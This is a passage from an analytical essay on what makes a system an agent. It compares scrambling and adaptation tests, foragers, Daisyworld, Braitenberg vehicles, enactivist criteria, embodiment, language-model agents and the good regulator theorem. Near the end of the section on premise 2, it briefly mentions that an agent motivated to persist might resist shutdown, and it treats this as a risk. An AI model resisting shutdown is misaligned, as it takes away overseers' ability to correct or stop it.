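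The main limitation here is that the forager barely affects its food supply. Sowinski and colleagues assume a small "back-reaction", meaning that the forager changes the average spacing of food by a fraction of only about $(R/L)^2$, where $L$ is the width of the field. If the field is a hundred times as wide as the sensing radius, that is one part in ten thousand. The forager does leave a patch with little food behind it, but the food grows back and the field as a whole stays the same. They note that with a stronger effect, harvesting would spread the food out and raise the upper speed, so a forager that could once live on chance encounters might no longer manage it. Their threshold measures how accurately a forager has to locate food, but it can't show whether a forager must take account of its own effect on the supply, because the model has almost no such effect.

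Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, considered this forager oversimplified and ran the test on a more realistic bacterium. ("MC" is molecular communication, the engineering of chemical signals.) Their simulated bacterium lives on a ten-by-ten grid, starves after twenty steps without food, and follows a moving food source. At each step it counts the nutrients around it. If the count is above zero and hasn't fallen, it continues straight. Otherwise it moves in a random direction.

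Normally the bacterium can count up to nine nutrients. The researchers capped the count at lower and lower numbers, did 20,000 runs at each setting, and recorded how many bacteria survived. Caps of four or more made little difference, but lower caps reduced survival considerably. With half as much food, a cap of three was enough, because there were rarely more than three nutrients to count.

The researchers also simulated a bacterium that stays in one place and eats whatever turns up there, a nearly pure case of a system that merely uses resources. Its position carried no significant information about where the food was, and it had the lowest survival rate of any version except the one they killed outright.

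### When the agent changes its surroundings

Three members of the forager team later studied a model in which the agent strongly affects its surroundings. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) gave a star of fluctuating brightness to Daisyworld, an imaginary planet that black and white daisies keep at a habitable temperature. They treated the daisies as the agent, and the planet's temperature and the star's brightness as the environment. They defined viability as the share of the habitable land that daisies covered.

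To measure the daisies' effect, they compared each planet with the same planet without daisies. The temperature follows the star on a bare planet, but it generally followed the star less closely where daisies thrived. Daisies covered most of the land when the correlation between daisies and environment was strong, and little of it when the correlation was weak. Coverage rose sharply at correlations of about 2.5 and 3.5 bits, though these figures depend on how one divides the data into bins. A biosphere may need the higher correlation to establish itself and the lower one to keep going.

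But this time the researchers didn't scramble anything, because working through all the possible interventions would have taken too much computation, so they don't claim that either point marks a strict threshold for semantic information. The omission is more serious here than it would have been for the forager, which has almost no effect on its supply. Daisies both respond to the temperature and change it, so a correlation between the two could come from either. And on a planet whose daisies have died out, daisy cover stays at zero whatever the temperature does, so the correlation vanishes because viability fell, not the other way round. A study that combined scrambling with agents that affect their own supply would come much closer to showing whether information about one's own effects helps one survive.

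### Changing what actions do

The adaptation test comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left otherwise.

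If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Going left works the other 30% of the time, so the mouse should go right. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 25% of the time. Going right now succeeds with probability $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$, so the mouse should go left. If it switches, it was going right because of what going right achieved. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left, instead of making the ice worse, would also make left the better choice.

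Some changes are not fair tests, so a mouse that carries on as before hasn't necessarily failed. If the ice gets only slightly worse, so that the mouse goes where it intends 60% of the time, going right still succeeds 58% of the time and the mouse has no reason to switch. If the ice gets much worse and the cheese also moves, the two changes cancel out and going right again succeeds 70% of the time.

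The mouse also has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting it in the same squares many times and looking at what it does once its behaviour has settled. This requirement is reasonable, but it lets a defender of almost any system excuse a failure by saying that the system wasn't properly informed. The clearest failures are systems that no amount of evidence would change. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

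The thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room fails in a more interesting way than the rock, because it receives evidence. It registers the falling temperature and keeps the heater on, which makes the room even colder. Its feedback still works, but only its designers could change the rule that switches the heater on when the room is cold.

A frozen policy, a trained network whose weights no longer change, fails for the same reason. Suppose a robot has learned to push boxes to the left, and someone swaps the wires to its motors. The network generally keeps producing the same commands for the same camera images. Had the wires been swapped during training, the robot would have earned less reward, and the training algorithm would have adjusted the weights until the boxes went left again. Kenton and colleagues think such cases show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness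 from whatever created them.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately left a system's history out of their scrambling test. Some philosophers hold that a black spot in a frog's vision means "fly" because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert rejected that account for their purposes because it depends on a system's past and doesn't apply to things that never evolved. In the scrambling test, a synthetic cell that works exactly like a bacterium gets the same result as the bacterium. The adaptation test, if it counts what made the system, would involve a laboratory for the synthetic cell and natural selection for the bacterium.

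### Adapting without a model

A system may not need a model to pass the adaptation test. For example, a mouse could repeat its last choice if it found cheese and switch if it didn't. When going right succeeds 70% of the time, this mouse goes right on 70% of trials in the long run. When the ice gets worse, it soon goes left on 70% of trials. It needs to remember only its last choice and whether that choice worked, and it has no estimate of how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to be.

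The habit gets the cheese 58% of the time, while always picking the better side would get it 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents only on the assumption that agents choose optimally, which this mouse doesn't do. But its behaviour changes when its actions have different results, even though no part of it predicts anything. Being sensitive to one's own effects is therefore a weaker property than having and using a model of them.

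Whether this mouse passes also depends on what counts as its policy. Its choice on a typical trial changes with the ice, but its habit, the rule that determines its next choice from past results, never changes. The same ambiguity affects any system with fixed weights and a memory.

A further step in the method is to suppose that the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse would then stop adjusting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. One could test a delivery robot in the same way by running it on a cable for a while, so that its deliveries no longer depend on the battery's charge, and then altering how fast the battery drains. If the robot no longer changes its behaviour in response, it was conserving charge only for the sake of its deliveries.

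### Altering what consumption does

To apply the adaptation test to resource use, a researcher changes how consumption affects the supply and checks whether consumption changes. A change in consumption is not enough to show adaptation. If the two-threshold pump is given a battery with half the capacity, an hour of pumping uses twice the share of its charge, so the pump runs for shorter spells. A flame would also burn for less time if each minute of burning used twice as much wax.

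A test can avoid this problem by comparing what the system does at the same reading before and after the change. At 12.2 volts, a pump that is already running keeps running with either the old battery or the new one, so it hasn't adapted. Its consumption fell only because the readings were different. An electrician who knew about the new battery might well have moved the thresholds.

The pump does better on the scrambling test. If the voltmeter showed readings recorded on another day, the pump would sometimes run when the battery was nearly flat, which shortens the life of many batteries. The information in the voltmeter reading therefore helps the pump and battery, treated as a single system, last longer. So the pump can pass the scrambling test and still fail the adaptation test.

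Foraging models show that the effects of consumption can change which policy is best. *Does Partial Consumption Help Foraging?* (2026) describes foragers that eat only when their energy reserve falls to a set threshold. In an earlier version of the model, foragers lived longest at one intermediate threshold. When eating doesn't always remove the food for good, raising the threshold past a certain point no longer shortens their lives. For a forager that can go 1,024 steps without food, that point is a reserve of about 31 steps. Each simulated forager has a fixed threshold, so on its own it would fail the adaptation test. A forager that learned its threshold from experience could pass, and so could a population in which thresholds evolved.

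The table applies both tests to six systems. The scrambling result for the bacterium comes from simulations by Brand and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues give the adaptation results for the thermostat and the frozen policy. The other entries are what the definitions seem to imply, and some are debatable.

| System | Does scrambling its information shorten its existence? | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt if one counts what made it? |
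|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Hardly | No | No comparable process made it |
| Virus | Yes, if suitable hosts live only in some places | No | Yes, through selection |
| Thermostat | Hardly | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Bacterium | Yes | Slightly | Yes, through selection |
| Frozen policy | Only if it controls something that must find its own energy or avoid damage | Generally no | Yes, through training |
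| Language-model agent | Hardly for the weights, possibly for a running agent | Often, within a task | Yes, through further training |

A virus senses very little, but its surface proteins fit particular hosts. If viruses are mostly found near hosts they fit, moving them at random would leave many unable to reproduce. The correlation between a virus's proteins and the hosts near it came from selection, not from anything the individual virus learned. The simulated bacterium has a fixed rule for swimming, so it would keep following nutrients even if they became poisonous. Real bacteria can also switch genes on and off in response to what they encounter, which is why the table says "slightly".

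The language-model agent is the hardest to classify. Its weights are frozen, but it chooses actions using a growing record of its past actions and their results. If that record shows that each web search now uses ten times as much of its budget, the agent may well search less, even with the same balance remaining. That change in behavior would count as adapting. But if its policy is defined as the fixed rule that maps the whole record to the next action, the agent is like the mouse with one habit. Under either description, searching less wouldn't show that the agent had forecast its spending, because it might only be following an instruction to avoid tools that use a lot of its budget.

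The persistence of a language model also depends heavily on what people know about it. Companies keep a model running, and users keep copying it, because they have found it useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for cases like this, in which the information that matters flows from the system to its environment. Their example is a person kept alive by an artificial pancreas, which measures the person's blood glucose and delivers insulin in response. Scrambling what users know about different models would probably affect which weights survive much more than scrambling any information the models hold about their users.

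### Who decides where the system ends

Many of these results depend on the researcher's choices, such as what to count as the system. The thermostat does badly in the scrambling test because it lasts just as long in a cold room as in a warm one. If the system is the whole house, including its water pipes, scrambling the thermostat's readings in winter could burst the pipes.

The choice of timescale matters just as much. Over an hour, a well-fed bird doesn't need its hidden food, so it does no better on the test than the hurricane. Over a million years, even rocks might pass. Limestone dissolves in rain, so it lasts longer in dry places. If the limestone that remains today is mostly in deserts, shuffling rocks between climates would destroy some of them sooner. But the rocks match their climates only because the badly placed ones have dissolved, not because any rock sensed anything.

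The test's result for a hurricane depends on the range of surroundings the researcher considers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert move hurricanes only to other places with warm water. If the range included cold water and dry land, many of the relocated storms would weaken, and the hurricane would appear to have had valuable information about where it was.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that these choices are subjective and suggest a way to make them more objective. One could search for the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the largest amount or value of semantic information, and so detect agents automatically. However, the search grows quickly with the number of variables. The daisy model's four variables can be divided into an agent and an environment in 14 ways, and 30 variables can be divided in more than a billion. The search also gives every system its most favourable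 description, including the hurricane and the limestone, so one would still have to decide how much semantic information makes a system an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures would be best for this purpose.

The researcher also chooses the measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use low entropy, which means the system is likely to be in one of relatively few states. This makes sense for living things, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms produce a living bacterium. But as they point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure wouldn't detect one turning into the other. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a paper on information in living systems, mentions the alternative of measuring how well a system avoids death-like states from which it can't return.

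A deeper objection is that staying in existence may be the wrong standard. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) proposes a more general measure of semantic information that doesn't center on a system's viability. This seems right for many artificial systems. A chess program, for example, uses information about the board to win games, but it goes on existing whether it wins or loses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that almost any goal pursued over time requires the system to keep existing. Their reply is a good reason to think that viability matters to most agents, but a weaker reason to treat information that serves only the goal as meaningless.

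The adaptation test avoids this problem because it checks whether the mouse responds to changes affecting the cheese, not whether it survives. But it has its own boundary problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, which variables count as decisions or goals depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, position will look like the goal. The result also depends on how long the researcher waits for the system to adapt, which may be an afternoon for a mouse, a year for a thermostat company and many generations for a virus. Waiting longer usually means counting more of the world as part of the agent.

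Dividing a system too finely can hide its agency. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning systems that has two components, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's only goal is to follow the critic's ratings. Someone who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the world or its reward, when the two components together are trying to influence both. Similarly, if one module of an AI agent forecasts spending and another picks the plan with the best forecast, a researcher who tested the modules separately might find that neither was trying to control the budget.

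## What a body and feedback add

The argument's second premise is that acting toward an end requires sensing. Some researchers think an agent also needs feedback on the results of its actions, a physical body, or something of its own to lose.

### Feedback in place of a fixed sequence

In *Feedback is central to agency*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour. Such a device steers the larger system around it toward a target in many different environments. Flint gives the example of a self-driving car. An engineer can program every turn in advance if the car only ever has to follow one precisely known route, but the car has to adjust to what its sensors register if there are other vehicles on the road and nobody knows beforehand where they will be.

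Even an empty road is hard for the car with the fixed program. If its steering is off by one degree, it will be about 1.7 metres to one side after 100 metres, roughly half the width of a lane. A car with the same fault can correct for it before the error adds up if it keeps checking the lane markings.

Premise 2 does not require feedback, because it allows all the sensing to happen before the action, as with the snake that sees the frog and then strikes. Flint's claim is stronger, since it requires that what happens during the action change what the device does.

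Flint describes two ways for the car to use feedback. It can follow a fixed rule, such as moving a little to the left whenever a vehicle on the right is too close, which is how a thermostat works. Or it can simulate what would happen under many possible plans and follow the best one, in which case it has a model and uses it to choose. But the real traffic will react to whichever plan the car picks, so a simulation that assumes other drivers won't react will get the car's own effects wrong.

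In Flint's view, even a planner doesn't strictly need separate beliefs about the traffic, but they save memory and computation. Without them, the car could search over pairs, each combining a possible explanation of its sensor readings with a possible plan. With 1,000 explanations and 1,000 plans, it would have a million pairs to check, whereas choosing an explanation first and then a plan takes only 2,000 checks. To search over pairs, the car would also have to store every reading it has ever taken.

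Flint's last example is a tree, which adapts very well and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't search over plans. It responds to changes in its resources, growing less where something blocks the light and extending its roots toward water if the water moves. But a tree can take months to respond, while a car may have only a second or two.

### The world as its own model

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that a robot doesn't need an internal model of the world if it senses the world often enough, because the world itself is always up to date and contains every detail. One robot he described, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. Herbert's arm reached out when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without a message from another part of the robot that a can was near. Its fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. They would also have closed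 on a can that someone put straight into Herbert's hand, because the robot had no expectation about what should happen next.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in a 1984 thought experiment. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light on the sensor makes that motor turn faster.

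Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. The left sensor drives the right wheel at speed 6, and the right sensor drives the left wheel at speed 4. The right wheel travels further, so the vehicle turns left, toward the lamp. As it turns, the two readings become equal and the vehicle straightens out. It then speeds up as the light gets brighter, until it hits the lamp.

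In a different wiring, each sensor connects to the motor on its own side and light slows the motor, so a wheel's speed is 10 minus its sensor's reading. With the same lamp, the left wheel now turns at speed 4 and the right wheel at speed 6. The vehicle again turns left, but it slows down as it approaches the lamp and stops when both sensors read 10.

If the lamp also charges the vehicle's battery, the vehicle has parked at its energy supply. Suppose charging gradually drains the lamp. When both readings have fallen to 5, both wheels turn at speed 5 and the vehicle drives away. Two wires make the vehicle respond to its own effect on a resource, although nothing in it makes a prediction. An observer could say it believes the lamp is running out, but that would be an attributed model.

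The vehicle's shape matters as well as its wiring. Because the sensors are some distance apart, the lamp's direction creates a difference between their readings. If both sensors were at the same point and faced the same way, the wires couldn't steer the vehicle.

Body shape can sometimes replace the controller. In the late 1980s the engineer Tad McGeer built a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope without a motor, sensor or computer, though it soon stops on level ground. Its legs swing like pendulums. A step that is too long loses more energy when the foot lands, which makes the next step shorter, so the gait settles down by itself. McGeer needed a good model of walking to design the machine, but the machine doesn't contain one.

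A body can also substitute for memory. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) discusses earlier work on controllers that respond only to their present input. Such a controller can sometimes solve a task that depends on the order of past events, but only if it can move around.

Suppose a robot without memory has to act differently depending on whether a red or a green lamp flashed first. If it is bolted to a bench, it can't do this, because its input after the two flashes is the same either way. Now suppose it has wheels, and rolls forward one metre when it sees red and turns left when it sees green. Red then green leaves it one metre ahead of where it started, while green then red leaves it one metre to the left. It faces left in both cases, so if there is a wall three metres to the left of the start, its distance sensor reads three metres in the first case and two in the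 second. The robot can act on this difference because its position has recorded the order of the flashes.

This worked because the robot's movements left a trace that it could sense later. Brooks's approach is limited because a robot can sense only the effects of what has already happened. It can read its current charge from a gauge, but no gauge shows how much charge it would have left after climbing the stairs.

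### Norms of the system's own

Braitenberg's vehicle drives toward a lamp because of how someone wired it. Enactivists, who explain minds by how living things maintain themselves, deny that such a machine has goals of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues set out three conditions for agency that a bacterium meets and a typical robot doesn't.

The first is individuality, which means that the system separates itself from its surroundings, without an observer drawing the boundary. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Each process in this network depends on another, supports another, and would run down in isolation. A process belongs to the cell if it belongs to the network. In the scrambling and adaptation tests, by contrast, a researcher chooses the boundary. A clock has no such network, and its parts make up one thing only because people use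 them to tell the time. If every boundary needed an observer, a second observer would have to draw the boundary around the first, and so on without end.

The second condition is that the system is the active source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These have trouble with the difference between diving off a cliff and falling off it, because the two look much the same after the first split second. Their solution is to ask whether the system changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

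$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

$S$ is the agent's state, $E$ is the environment's state, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which the agent and environment affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes $p$, which is part of $Q$, during some period $T$. For example, the diver's leg muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then causes the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete.

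The third condition is normativity, which means that the system regulates what it does by a standard that comes from the system itself and that it can fail to meet. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts in the person's own body but doesn't follow such a standard. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's body sets the standard, since its temperature has to stay within certain limits, but the mother is the source of the action. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions.

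Barandiaran and colleagues connect norms to self-maintenance because they want a standard that would exist even if nobody were watching. A living thing has such a standard because it falls apart unless certain things happen. If a bacterium gets no food for long enough, its reactions stop and it ceases to exist, so what it needs to do follows from how it is organised. The laws of physics don't provide a standard of this kind, since a planet can't fail to obey them. A target set for a machine doesn't either, since it depends on the designer.

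One objection is that people often act against their own survival. A hunger striker, for example, is clearly an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they say norms may also come from other self-sustaining patterns, such as psychological or cultural ways of life. But this makes it harder to say which systems are not agents. A company's routines, for example, also support one another and might collapse if enough of them stopped.

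The bacterium meets these conditions with very little information about its own effects. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it registers only whether a concentration is rising or falling, and has no information that it is moving through space. So a system doesn't seem to need to use a model of those effects to have norms of its own.

### When self-maintenance is not enough

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, set a higher bar. They start with a theoretical model of a cell that makes and maintains all the machinery it needs to keep making itself. They add a way to sense and respond:

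$$X \xrightarrow{\alpha} Y \xrightarrow{\beta} Z$$

$X$ is a signal from outside, $Y$ is a signal inside the cell, and $Z$ is the cell's response. They then remove this chain. The remaining system still makes and repairs itself, so it is autonomous in their sense, but they conclude that it is not an agent because it cannot adjust how it interacts with the environment.

This closely matches the argument's contrast between persisting and acting, but it follows from how López-Díaz and Gershenson define agency, so it isn't independent evidence for the contrast.

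Feedback like a thermostat's wouldn't be enough for López-Díaz and Gershenson either, because designers chose what the thermostat measures, what it controls and what counts as success. They require the system to produce and maintain its own arrangements for sensing and control. They also require anticipation, meaning that the system's internal organisation, rather than a separately installed forecasting module, shapes its present behaviour in light of possible later states.

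One proposed test for anticipation has two parts. An experimenter first measures how much a system's internal variables improve predictions of its future viability, compared with predictions based only on its present surroundings and reactions. The experimenter then disrupts those variables and measures how much worse the system gets at acting to stay viable, while controlling for general damage. A system has to show both effects, because variables that only improve predictions may be a side effect of something else, and variables that do harm when disrupted but don't improve predictions may be part of ordinary feedback.

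This test comes closer than the scrambling or adaptation tests to detecting a model that the system uses. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their programme of measurements as preliminary. If their definition is right, every agent has to anticipate, so something like premise 3 would be true by definition. But then a disagreement about whether a bacterium is an agent couldn't be settled until someone measured whether it anticipates.

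### Bodies that the world can change

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that having a body matters mainly because it makes an agent's sensors, policy and actuators part of the environment's state. Anything that changes the environment can therefore change the agent. A robot's camera might get noisier as its battery runs down, its motors might weaken with wear, and heat might slow its processor. Most simulated agents are only slightly exposed to such changes. Training changes their policy, but nothing in the simulated world can damage their sensors or change how they learn.

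An embodied agent can also reach a state where none of its actions has any effect and nobody will reset it. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe such states with a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. If each of four moves reliably takes a robot to a different place, its empowerment over one step is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the battery is flat, all four commands leave the robot where it is, and its empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period has a reason to avoid a flat battery, even if nobody rewards it for charging.

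They conclude that such an agent needs a rich model of the world that includes the condition of its own sensors and actuators. As support, they cite simulated agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states. These agents go straight to food when their energy is low and explore more freely when it isn't.

That result shows that a general drive can produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation, but not that the agent needs a model, because a much simpler agent could follow the rule "find food when energy falls below 20%". The tree and the bacterium are also counterexamples to the strongest form of the claim, since the world can change every part of them and they cope without anything like a rich model. Being vulnerable makes it more harmful for an agent to ignore its own effects, but a rule that works well enough can still replace a forecast.

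### Why a moving body is not the point

*Glamour muscles* (Beaulieu and Kriegman, 2023) argues that a moving body is neither necessary nor sufficient for embodiment. It isn't sufficient because a typical robot maps a fixed set of inputs to a fixed set of outputs, as an image classifier does, and its designers decided in advance what it can sense and how it can move. Beaulieu and Kriegman call such machines "glamour muscles" because they copy the appearance of living bodies but take no real part in forming or maintaining themselves. Movement isn't necessary because choosing an action in physical space does not differ in principle from choosing one in a more abstract space, such as language.

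By their own standard, an embodied system takes part in making and maintaining its body, and resists its own destruction. A phone doesn't meet this standard. Someone can program it to send increasingly urgent reminders as its battery runs down, but running out of power makes no practical difference to the phone, because its owner can plug it in the next day and it will work as before.

They contrast it with a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask grew metal threads in a solution by passing current through it, and gave more current to the growths whose output responded to sound. The threads became sensitive to vibration, although nobody had designed a part to detect it. The current, a resource, had shaped what the device could sense. But Pask decided which growths got the current, so the device met the standard of building its own sensor much better than the standard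 of having its own norms.

Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that can't move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. Much of the apparent conflict between this conclusion and the view that agency requires embodiment comes from different uses of the word "embodiment". Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, argues that agency requires embodiment, meaning that an agent must be able to sense and manipulate an external world. Miller accepts that this world could be a limited one, such as a simple game. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, which excludes any system without a model, whatever it can do.

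### Do software agents have the relevant feedback?

Suppose a company gives a language-model agent $20 to fix a bug in a program. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits the code again. The error messages depend on its last edit and affect what it does next. This is feedback in Flint's sense. A chatbot that answers without tools has less of it. Each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next word, but nothing comes back from the world until the user replies.

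A system can have feedback about one of its effects and not about another. If the software that runs the agent shows it the remaining balance after every step, the agent has feedback on both its code and its spending. If the software only stops the agent when the money runs out, the agent may get excellent feedback on its edits and none on its spending. In either case, it may get no information about how much electricity it uses.

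Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) gives the best case for counting such systems as agents. It treats agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims toward light ranks low on this profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. Current AI agents rank higher because they can change things in the world and form and evaluate plans.

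Chai and Railton acknowledge that people still set most of these systems' goals. A passenger, for example, chooses where a driverless taxi goes. But the taxi has to monitor the road whoever chose the destination. This seems decisive for premise 2, because the amount of sensing a task requires doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

The opposing case is that these systems have no goals of their own. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) measures language models against enactivist criteria and concludes that they "fall decisively short". They don't sustain themselves, people define what counts as success in their training, and they mainly react to what they are given. The paper accepts that tools make a model a more active source of what happens. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise think that current AI systems don't maintain themselves or have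 norms of their own, though they don't rule out that a non-living system could.

In the coding example, nothing happens to the model if the money runs out, and the company can start it again the next day. The failure matters to the company, but on the enactivist view it isn't a failure for the agent.

Critics could add that a system with nothing at stake may monitor only what its designers thought to show it. Beaulieu and Kriegman wrote in 2023 that existing machines can't change what counts as an input unless their designers have provided for it. This is less of a limitation for an agent that can write and run programs. To check whether a disk is filling up, for example, the agent can write a script that measures the free space and then read the result. Beaulieu and Kriegman could reply that its designers had to let it run programs in the first place. That's true, but the same permission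 covers many measurements that no designer listed.

A software agent can also be embodied in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues use if it can alter the computer it works on, because its actions can then damage its own means of remembering, sensing or acting. It can fill the disk that stores its notes, delete a tool it needs or change the password that gives it access. The agent usually can't reach the server that holds its model's weights, so it is only partly embodied. But a warehouse robot that takes its commands from a distant server is in much the same position, because an accident can break its arm without affecting the policy that controls it.

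### What is left of premise 2

Feedback is the best-supported part of the premise, but not every action needs it. A fixed sequence can work in one known setting, and a single look beforehand can be enough for a short action. An action needs feedback if it lasts long enough, or conditions vary enough, for errors to build up that nobody has allowed for. If the action could fail because a resource runs out, it also needs feedback on that resource, unless someone has provided a large enough reserve.

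An agent can get feedback without a physical body, as the coding agent does. Moving parts don't guarantee feedback either, since a pump on a timer gets none. A body gives an agent's actions more ways to affect the agent itself, such as by wearing out a motor or overheating a processor, so the agent may need feedback about more effects.

Whether something must be at stake for the system depends on what "an end" means. If only a self-maintaining system can have ends, premise 2 doesn't apply to thermostats, driverless taxis or coding agents. That would exclude many of the systems the argument is supposed to cover, even though they can still drain a battery or overspend a budget. Feedback on a resource is useful if the task fails when the resource runs out, even when nothing is at stake for the system. An agent motivated to persist might also resist being shut down, which is a reason not to give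 machines stakes of their own just to make them better agents. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they favour building such machines.

None of this yet requires a prediction. The vehicle at the lamp gets feedback on the resource it is using up, and it leaves when the light fades. It can leave only because the lamp dims while the vehicle still has enough charge to drive away.

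## Whether every successful controller contains a model

The vehicle at the lamp is a counterexample to premise 3, which holds that acting reliably requires a model of what one's actions do. But a theorem from cybernetics seems to prove that even this vehicle contains a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that making a model had gone "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who designs a regulator, and that a brain must also learn by forming models. Several later theorems have similar-sounding conclusions, but these theorems use "model" to mean quite different things, most of them much weaker than a prediction of what one's actions will do.

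### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in state $S$, a regulator takes action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by the entropy $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$.

Suppose the system is the weather around a greenhouse, and the regulator can switch on a heater, open the vents or do nothing. The table gives the resulting temperature inside.

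| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | Right | Too hot | Too hot |
| Nothing | Too cold | Right | Too hot |
| Vents open | Too cold | Right | Right |

If the three kinds of day are equally common and the regulator never does anything, the three outcomes are also equally common, and their entropy is about 1.58 bits. If the regulator instead opens the vents on hot days, does nothing on mild days, and tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat, the temperature is right five times out of six, and the entropy falls to 0.65 bits. Heating on every cold day reduces the entropy to zero.

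The proof generalises this last step. If a regulator gets different outcomes on the same kind of day, it can do better by shifting toward whichever of them is already more common overall, because making an uneven distribution more uneven lowers its entropy. So the best possible regulator gets only one outcome on each kind of day.

On mild days, doing nothing and opening the vents both work, so the regulator could toss a coin to choose between them. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". A simpler one takes one fixed action for each kind of day. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$. They call this a model because the regulator's actions are then the system's states mapped by $h$.

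But $h$ may carry no information. Suppose the owner fits insulated blinds that keep the greenhouse at the right temperature in any weather. A regulator that closes them every day is perfectly successful and as simple as possible. Its action is still a function of the weather, but because that function is constant, nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The measure of success is also odd, because a heater that scorches the plants at the same temperature every day would score just as well, since the temperature has zero entropy.

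People still disagree about how much the theorem proves. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, accepts that regulation requires internal models and that a thermostat contains one, but denies that this makes the thermostat conscious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets the theorem aside because real settings are very unlikely to satisfy its premises. The second response seems better. For a thermostat, the relation Conant and Ashby describe is only that the heater is on when the room is cold, which is at most an attributed model.

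### Adding memory and changing goals

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He objects that a regulator could copy the state it receives and count as a model of it, and that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly.

The second complaint is fairly easy to answer. Suppose the greenhouse's regulator sees only a weather forecast, $X$. If two forecasts imply the same chances of a cold, mild or hot day, the same action is best for both, and a regulator that treated them differently would be unnecessarily complex. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it worked out the probabilities $P(S \mid X)$ and chose its action from those alone. Wentworth proved this for regulators that maximise expected utility, and *A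 Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to those that minimise entropy.

That essay's author stresses that the theorem is about behaviour, not internal structure. A card on the greenhouse wall listing what to do for each forecast would satisfy it. One commenter objected that an ordinary thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't describe any real control system. The author conceded that it is a toy model.

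Wentworth's main result adds a memory and a set of possible tasks. The regulator receives information $X$ and keeps only a summary of it, $M$. Later it receives further information, $Y$, which determines its task, and it must act using only $M$ and $Y$.

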